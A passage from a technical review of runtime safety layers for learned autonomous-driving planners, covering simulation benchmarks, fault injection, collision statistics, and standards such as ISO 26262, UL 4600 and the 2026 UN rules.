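| CARLA with Bench2Drive | Scripted events and reactive vehicles | The whole chain from rendered camera images to the brakes | Computing delays, if the simulator waits for each command |
| nuPlan | Replayed, or follows a simple car-following rule | Situations recorded in real cities | With replay, how others respond to an intervention |
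| NAVSIM | Replayed | Checking single plans made from real camera images | Repeated interventions, handing control back |
| CommonRoad | Mostly fixed paths, with an optional link to a traffic simulator | Formal checks of trajectories and traffic rules | Perception errors |

Replay is a particular problem for mediators because an intervention makes the car behave differently from the one in the recording. Suppose a mediator wrongly brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s, and the recorded car 15 m behind was driving at the same speed. In the replay, that car keeps its speed and hits the braking car after 2.7 seconds at a relative speed of 11 m/s, whereas a real driver would probably have braked.

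Shu, Hong and Guo (2026) tested GuardLTF, the safety layer described in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, in scenes reconstructed from nuPlan recordings. GuardLTF holds a stationary car until the way ahead is clear. In 76 scenes, the replayed vehicle behind drove into the waiting car. Letting the car creep forward on a clear road reduced this number to 39. The test can't show how many of these collisions would have happened with real drivers.

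Reactive traffic can bias results in the other direction by making false interventions look harmless. Simulated drivers that follow a simple rule are never distracted, so they usually brake in time when the car ahead stops for no reason. SafetyNet's 95% reduction in collisions, for example, comes from a simulation in which other vehicles could brake to avoid the car.

Waymo considers replay insufficient because the surrounding traffic ignores what the car does. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives an example of a misleading replay result. Training on one set of scenes gave the driving network DiffusionDrive the lowest collision rate in a replay test. In closed-loop tests, however, it collided in 38.8% of cases, slightly more than the 37.5% before the extra training.

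NAVSIM simplifies the test more than nuPlan does. It takes one plan for the next four seconds, simulates a car following it, and scores the result against recorded traffic. A mediator that would intervene repeatedly can therefore intervene only once. *DriveSafer* (2026) reports a NAVSIM score of 90.3, 2.2 points above DiffusionDrive. *DriveSafer* combines safety-related training with alternative trajectories for plans that leave the drivable area, so the gain doesn't measure the value of a runtime layer alone.

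The scoring software can fail too. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) traces an inverted ranking of driving agents to a numerical failure in NAVSIM's simulation code. The finding applies to one configuration only, but it supports including an agent that drives blind and checking that it ranks last.

In MetaDrive, training and test roads overlapped. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) found that the default pool of 100 scenarios made test runs repeat training scenarios, and recommended a pool of 10,000. Tetteh and Fleming later found that this doesn't help, because the simulator then treats test scenario 10,000 as scenario 0, 10,001 as scenario 1, and so on. A policy tested on roads it was trained on may propose fewer dangerous actions, so a mediator may intervene less often than it would on new roads.

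As in the ROSE-Drive tests, CARLA usually waits for each command, so CLRE's driving scores don't reflect its computing time. On a fast desktop computer, CLRE and its driving network together take about 232 milliseconds per control step, more than the 50 milliseconds the simulation allows.

Failures found in simulation can also occur in real vehicles. *V&V of Planning, Decision-Making, and Control* reports that when researchers repeated simulated tests on a closed track, most of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and most of the safe cases remained safe.

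### Results with and without a safety layer

The next table compares learned planners with and without a safety layer. CLRE's results come from all 220 Bench2Drive routes. Fail2Drive tests unusual situations in CARLA, and InterDrive tests several automated cars that get in each other's way. For GuardLTF, an incident is an at-fault collision or a departure from the road.

| Safety layer | Test | Collisions or incidents | Progress or success |
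|---|---|---|---|
| GuardLTF, basic safeguards | 3,625 nuPlan scenes | 103 → 90 | Mean score 0.936 → 0.924 |
| GuardLTF, full system | Same scenes | 103 → 45 | Mean score 0.936 → 0.957 |
| CLRE | 220 Bench2Drive routes | 117 → 97 | Route completion 56% → 72% |
| AutoAgent0, trajectory check only | Fail2Drive | 0.445 → 0.095 per route | Success 63% → 60% |
| AutoAgent0, full system | Fail2Drive | 0.445 → 0.145 per route | Success 63% → 83% |
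| Argus | 46 InterDrive routes | 133 → 26 | Route completion 97% → 79% |
| CoSafe | Same routes | 133 → 6 | Route completion 97% → 91% |

Layers that mainly reject plans or stop the car reduce collisions, but they also reduce progress. The full versions of GuardLTF and AutoAgent0 recover the lost progress because they also supply better alternatives. In AutoAgent0, however, driving around obstacles causes some collisions that waiting would have avoided. GuardLTF's full version also includes a newly trained trajectory generator, so its gain isn't due to mediation alone.

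A safety layer can replace one kind of failure with another. When Argus was used with the driving network VAD, it prevented about 80% of the collisions, but deadlocks between cars rose from 1 to 16. Its formal guarantee depends on accurate perception, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to perception errors.

*AutoAgent0* also reports tests of other mediators around the same network on 160 routes. The success rate was 64% with no mediator, 56% with RSS braking, 49% with a predictive controller that adjusted only the speed, and 46% with a monitor that slowed the car when the network seemed uncertain. The AutoAgent0 team adapted these methods itself and ran each route once, so better-tuned versions might score higher.

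Averages can also hide scenes where a safety layer lowers the score. GuardLTF raised the score in 411 scenes and lowered it in 176. Results also depend on which scenes are tested. The basic safeguards lowered the mean score in the table but raised it from 0.921 to 0.971 on the organisers' 1,000 hidden test scenes. One possible reason is that fewer of the hidden scenes start with a stationary car, which the safeguards tend to keep stopped for too long.

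Rules written for particular failures may not help elsewhere. Shu and colleagues derived six refinements from individual incidents. These removed 10 incidents from the scenes they were based on, but none of the 25 incidents in 1,791 other scenes.

### Injecting faults into high-level commands

A good planner rarely proposes dangerous actions, so engineers often create such proposals deliberately, a method called fault injection. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a simulated crossing with 200 fault conditions, about 50 runs of each, and 9,000 runs without faults. A run ends when the car crosses safely, causes a collision or halts indefinitely, so a car that never moves is not counted as a success.

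In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri injected faults into a planner's high-level commands. Their simulated car in highway-env had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal within a fuel budget. The faults made the planner skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste too much fuel.

Their monitor predicts both the car's motion and its progress on the trip several steps ahead. It rejects a command if a predicted state is unsafe or makes the trip impossible to complete. A fallback then keeps the car in its lane and reduces its speed. They compared six configurations, with 108 runs of each:

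| Configuration | Trips completed | Faults detected | Restricted-area violations | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.44 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Mission check on the current state | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 30.3 |
| Traffic-safety check on predicted states | 0.48 | 0 | 0.31 | 2.8 |
| ORCA (collision avoidance) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.41 | 49.6 |
| Simplex (traffic safety only) | 0.44 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
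| Traffic and mission check on predicted states | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 5.4 |

The completion rates have 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.09. The full monitor took 0.08 milliseconds per step, compared with about 12 for Simplex.

The scores for ORCA and Simplex in this comparison are weak evidence of how well they prevent collisions. Neither receives any information about checkpoints, restricted areas or fuel, so neither could have detected these faults. Both are also adaptations, ORCA from research on robots that avoid one another and Simplex from Simplex-Drive, which handles lane changes.

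Two other rows allow a fairer comparison. Adding the mission check to the traffic-safety check on predicted states raises completion from 0.48 to 0.73. Checking only the current state detects 41% of the faults but doesn't improve completion, apparently because it often detects them too late. Both prediction and the mission check therefore seem necessary.

The number of steps predicted also matters. With one or two predicted steps, the car completed just over half its trips and used the fallback about 16 times per run. With four or more, it completed 72% to 73% and used the fallback about five times per run.

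Tsai and Hariri measured false interventions in runs without faults. The monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, with no clear trend as the number of steps grew. The completion rates were 0.67, 0.83 and 1.00, which suggests that each setting had only six runs. If so, the test is too small to show which setting causes the fewest false interventions.

The 108 runs also provide less evidence than 108 independent runs would. They use three random seeds, three checkpoint layouts and two variants of fault duration, which makes 18 combinations. The published confidence intervals match those for 108 independent runs. If runs within a combination tend to succeed or fail together, these intervals are too narrow.

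The planner in the main experiment is rule-based, so the faults don't represent the mistakes of a learned planner. In a pilot with 36 runs per configuration, Tsai and Hariri replaced it with a network trained for ordinary highway driving. The network completed 28% of trips alone, 25% with Simplex and 75% with the full monitor. The network hadn't been trained on trips with checkpoints, so the pilot mainly shows that the monitor can work with a different source of commands.

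In the pilot, the rule-based planner with the same monitor also completed 75% of trips. The two planners are very different, so their similar results make it unclear how much the fallback contributes. Testing the fallback alone could show this, but the study doesn't include that test.

The failures also suggest that a better fallback would help more than a better monitor. Tsai and Hariri examined 30 unsuccessful runs with their monitor. The car failed to stay safe in traffic in 24 runs and entered a restricted area in 6. The fallback had intervened in all 30, and the monitor had detected the mission fault late or not at all in only 9.

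### What a test without collisions proves

Suppose a mediator completes 108 independent runs without a collision. If the probability of a collision is p per run, the chance of such a result is

(1 − p)^108

This chance falls to 5% when p is 2.7%. A collision rate of one in 37 runs is therefore still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. A convenient approximation for n runs without a collision is

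p ≤ 3/n

which gives 2.8% for 108 runs. To show that the rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million runs without a collision. If only 18 of the 108 runs were effectively independent, the exact limit would rise from 2.7% to 15%.

In highway-env tests by Bombarda and colleagues, there were 210 crashes in 400 runs without their mediator and one crash in 800 runs with it. However, 200 of the 210 crashes involved agents trained to crash. With the ordinary agent on a three-lane road, crashes fell from 10 in 100 runs to none in 100, which is still consistent with a true crash rate of up to 3%.

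The one crash with the mediator occurred when the agent made one decision a second. The simulator reported only the four nearest vehicles ahead, so the mediator detected the relevant one too late. With two decisions a second, there were no crashes in 100 runs. Faster decisions may not have solved the problem, though, because if the crash rate had stayed at one in 50, there would still have been a 13% chance of no crashes in 100 runs.

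Fault injection makes dangerous situations more common in tests, but the failure rates it produces apply only when a fault occurs. If a mediator fails to stop 1% of injected faults, its failure rate on the road also depends on how often such faults occur there and whether the injected faults resemble real ones.

### Isolating one layer on the road

By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. With that distance, even a type of crash that never occurred could have a true rate of up to 1.5 per 100 million miles. The mileage is evidence about the whole system, including its sensors, maps, planner and validation layer. It doesn't establish how much the validation layer contributes, as these two invented systems show:

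| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals by the planner | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Share that the mediator stops | 99% | 90% |
| Dangerous proposals executed | 1 per million miles | 1 per million miles |
| Dangerous proposals in 200 million miles | 20,000 | 2,000 |

Both systems have the same record on the road, although System B's mediator misses ten times the share of dangerous proposals that System A's does. If a software update doubled the number of dangerous proposals, crashes would double in both systems, and mileage alone wouldn't show which component to improve. Engineers also need to record how often each safety layer received a dangerous proposal.

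A safety layer can be tested on the road in shadow mode, in which it receives live data and records when it would intervene but can't change the commands. Pek and Althoff's test near Munich worked in a similar way. Shadow mode is useful for counting false interventions, because engineers can see whether the car continued safely without the correction. It can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the correction. In a driverless car, a new layer can run in shadow mode only while an existing one remains in control.

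When a mediator has control, engineers can log each intervention with the rejected proposal, the sensor data and the rule that caused the rejection. A large fleet produces too many logs for people to review. Waymo uses a separate AI model, the Critic, to look for poor driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week. A similar model could sort interventions into justified and false ones, but its mistakes would distort both counts.

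A log also doesn't show what would have happened without the intervention. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that real driving never reveals how the same situation would have turned out with a different action. Its benchmark therefore runs the same CARLA scene several times, changing only the car's action or whether a particular event occurs. Engineers can do the same for a logged intervention by reconstructing the scene and simulating it with and without the mediator. The simulation with the mediator should reproduce what happened on the road. The one without it depends on assumptions about how other people would behave, so engineers should repeat it with different assumptions.

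Resimulation can also test whether an alarm would have been useful. Chahine and colleagues took 85 simulated collisions in which only their new detector had given a timely alarm, and repeated them with full braking from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided 82 of the 85. They have not yet run the control test, in which the car brakes equally hard at times without an alarm. Until they do, the result shows that braking prevents most of these collisions, but not how much the alarm's timing matters.

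## Standards and safety cases

A safety case combines evidence from crash investigations, simulations and proofs into one structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides this top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

For a driverless car with a learned planner and a mediator, the top claim could be that the car poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, calls a risk unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The argument below the top claim might look like this:

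| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The planner rarely proposes anything dangerous | Closed-loop tests without the mediator | The test roads resemble the training roads |
| The mediator rejects dangerous proposals in time | Proof of the check, fault injection, timing tests | The injected faults don't resemble the planner's own mistakes |
| The mediator has correct information about the road | Sensor tests, comparison of separate channels | The planner and the mediator miss the same pedestrian |
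| The fallback ends in a safe state | Track tests, simulations of wet and icy roads | The car stops in a dangerous place or moves off too soon |
| False interventions do less harm than the mediator prevents | Shadow mode, tests with reactive traffic | Real drivers behind the car react more slowly |
| All this stays true after release | Fleet monitoring, new tests after each update | An update changes what the planner proposes |

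The claim about the mediator's information is the weakest link because the claims about rejection and the fallback both depend on it.

### Integrity levels and how to split them

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Hazards rated below A require only ordinary quality management (QM).

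A fault that makes a car accelerate towards the vehicle ahead can kill, and cars spend much of their time following others. Under ISO 26262, this hazard is rated ASIL B if at least 99% of drivers could brake in time. In a driverless car nobody can brake, so the same hazard is rated ASIL D.

A planner with millions of learned parameters is a poor candidate for ASIL D, but ISO 26262 permits decomposition, which splits a requirement between two components. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two levels must add up to the original, so a D requirement can become C and A, B and B, or D and QM. Where one component performs a function and the other guards it, the standard recommends giving the guard the higher level. A designer could therefore develop the mediator to D and leave the planner at QM.

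The standard allows a requirement to be split between two components only if they are sufficiently independent, which engineers have to support with an analysis of failures that share a cause or spread from one component to the other. Each component must also be able to meet the original requirement by itself. The targets for random hardware failures don't change, so splitting a requirement doesn't permit a less reliable chip. The letters describe how carefully a company developed something, not how likely it is to fail, so multiplying two Bs doesn't give a failure probability.

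### Koopman's doer and checker

Philip Koopman calls this arrangement the doer/checker pattern. The doer drives, and the checker checks whether the doer's output is acceptable. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Koopman and Michael Wagner recommended it particularly for machine learning, because a simple checker can use conventional software even if the doer can't.

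A mediator is attractive partly because it can reduce the driving needed to show that a vehicle meets a safety target. Suppose a manufacturer will tolerate one executed dangerous proposal per million hours. Showing this directly takes about three million hours of driving in which no dangerous proposal is executed. If the planner makes one dangerous proposal every 100 hours, the vehicle meets the same target as long as the mediator misses no more than one in 10,000. To show that, engineers need to test the mediator on about 30,000 dangerous proposals, which they can generate in simulation, and it must catch them all.

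If 1% of the planner's dangerous proposals result from objects that neither component detects, the mediator misses at least 1%, and the car executes a dangerous proposal every 10,000 hours, 100 times as often as the target allows. A strong checker allows the planner to be weaker only for mistakes the checker can detect. Koopman has treated perception as the hard case for the pattern because checking whether a list of obstacles is complete can be as difficult as producing it.

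The checker also needs enough authority over the vehicle's controls. A mediator can't meet the requirement by itself if its calculations use 8 m/s² of braking but a later layer limits braking to 3.5 m/s². In Tempe, the Volvo's own emergency braking system could not brake the car while Uber's software was driving.

Koopman also cautions that when the checker in the basic pattern rejects a proposal, it shuts down both itself and the doer, so a driverless car needs a separate fallback with its own evidence of safety. A checker failure can also go unnoticed until the planner makes a dangerous proposal, so the checker needs regular tests of its own.

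### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 (2022), on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without a broken part, as in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes. Their causes include sensors or algorithms that aren't good enough for a situation, incomplete specifications, and misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen.

Under the standard, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They address known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to address because engineers must first find them, through varied testing and through monitoring after release.

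In the decomposition described above, a planner that requests +1 m/s² too close to the car ahead may be behaving exactly as trained, with no malfunction. An ASIL D mediator can likewise execute its code correctly but underestimate how hard the car ahead will brake, or brake for a shadow. Neither problem would count as a fault under ISO 26262 alone.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to components that use AI. Developers following it derive safety requirements for the component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, specify and check the training and test data, analyse how wrong outputs could cause harm, and monitor the component in use. It doesn't set a maximum error rate for all networks. The specification applies to a perception network inside the mediator as well as to the planner, so developers who rely on the mediator for safety still have to assure an AI component if the mediator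 uses one for perception.

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, which was first published in 2020. The standard requires a safety case for the vehicle and everything its safety depends on, including maintenance, remote staff and software updates. The developer works through long lists of topics, addressing each one or explaining why it doesn't apply, and an independent assessor then examines the result. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a mediator, a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

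UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. Suppose the safety case assumes that the planner makes one dangerous proposal every 100 hours, but the fleet records one every 50. The claim is then false even if the safety layer has caught them all, and the developer has a reason to act before there is a crash.

### The United Nations rules in late 2026

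In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum added identical rules to two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. The 1998 agreement, which the United States, China and Canada use, does not provide for mutual recognition. Each member would decide through its own national process how much of the rules to adopt, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

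UN Regulation 185, the version of the rules under the 1958 Agreement, is not yet in force, although headlines described the rules as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027. No authority can approve a car under it before then.

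According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and on-road monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. The general standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir calls the approach technology-neutral. A manufacturer could therefore make a mediator between planner and controls central to its safety case, or try to make the case without one.

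Some questions that matter for mediators are still open. GlobalAutoRegs lists an October 2026 proposal from Japan to examine whether end-to-end networks need their own requirements, because investigators may be unable to find out why such a network made a decision. A British paper from September raises questions about how to define the state a car reaches after a fallback and what the car must do afterwards. The European Commission has tested possible safety indicators on 1,402 recorded crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving better than time-to-collision did, scoring 0.883 against 0.832 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

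### What national and EU approvals ask for

Britain plans to combine technical approval with a separate authorisation that tests whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. In its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government proposes to judge this by behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The government considered a standard above that of a careful and competent driver but rejected it, partly because nobody had defined one that could be measured. In the United States, NHTSA is updating guidance that remains voluntary, and is taking comments until July 2027. China plans national rules that are more detailed than the UN text.

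The EU already has specific requirements, which cover driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on predefined routes and in automated valet parking. The following come from the 2022 text, which the Commission has since amended:

| Requirement | What a mediator could contribute |
|---|---|
| Don't hit a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has cut in | A distance rule or fallback check |
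| Don't hit a vehicle that cuts in, above a minimum time-to-collision | Immediate hard braking |
| Aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² in a minimal risk manoeuvre, except after a severe failure | A clip on the fallback |
| With standing or unbelted passengers, normally stay within 2.4 m/s² of combined horizontal acceleration and 5 m/s³ of jerk | Command limits, with an exception for emergencies |
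| Leave a minimal risk condition only once self-checks or an operator confirm that its cause has gone | A block on requests to move |

The first requirement is stricter than it looks because it refers to the hardest braking the car ahead can achieve, whereas RSS uses a chosen value. If that car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the RSS distance in the car-following example rises from 51.3 to 54.1 m.

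For cut-ins, the minimum time-to-collision that the European Commission sets corresponds to

v_rel / 2β + ρ + τ/2

Here v_rel is the closing speed, β is the automated car's braking (6 m/s² with belted passengers), ρ is its delay (0.1 s) and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking (0.3 s). If a car travelling at 15 m/s cuts in front of one travelling at 20 m/s, the threshold is 0.67 seconds, or a gap of 3.3 m. The rule applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If a mediator's commands then passed through limits of 3.5 m/s² on deceleration and 2.5 m/s³ on jerk, the car would need a gap of about 7.3 m and would fail. The rule applies in all weather, but no car brakes at 6 m/s² on ice, so a manufacturer would have to keep the car off icy roads or justify different values.

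None of these requirements calls for a separate component between the planner and the actuators. The closest is a rule that the safety concept must include the possibility of falling back to partial operation or a backup system. The car must record emergency manoeuvres and minimal risk manoeuvres, but not milder corrections, such as a barrier function reducing acceleration from +1 m/s² to −0.28 m/s². An authority would therefore have to request additional records to find out how much the car depends on its mediator.

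The rules would not necessarily have prevented the injury in San Francisco either. They require a vehicle to aim to stop after a crash and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is roughly what the Cruise taxi was attempting when it pulled over.

### What TÜV SÜD assessed at Mobileye

In May 2026, Mobileye announced that TÜV SÜD had certified its safety approach for Level 4. The underlying document, dated March, is a formal recommendation for an audit report. TÜV SÜD's auditors spent a year reviewing Mobileye's processes, policies and division of safety responsibilities at several sites, and found that the company's safety management system conformed to the EU regulation.

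This finding is about Mobileye's processes. It makes approval of a vehicle with Mobileye's system easier to obtain, but an authority still has to grant that approval for a particular type of vehicle. It also doesn't establish that Mobileye's redundant channels fail independently or that its RSS parameters suit a particular city. TÜV SÜD issued another certificate on 22 October, for automatic emergency braking. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that the audit found the development process in line with ISO 21448, so this certificate is also about a process.

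Mobileye's driverless system will run on a version of the Linux operating system from the supplier Elektrobit. I-Connect007's *Elektrobit, Mobileye Announce Collaboration for Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* (2026) describes this operating system as assessed against functional safety standards for cars. Assessing this component supports a claim that it will run the driving software as intended, but the driving software could still overlook a cyclist.

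Evidence of road safety has to come from outcomes. The British consultation cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. This is much stronger evidence about harm than any audit, but it applies only to one company's cars in the places where they drove, and to the whole system rather than its safety layer.

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are too few to show whether a system meets the EU regulation's limit. The regulation suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for new systems. Showing from road data alone that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 30 km/h, that is 900 million km (about 560 million miles), almost three times Waymo's driverless mileage.
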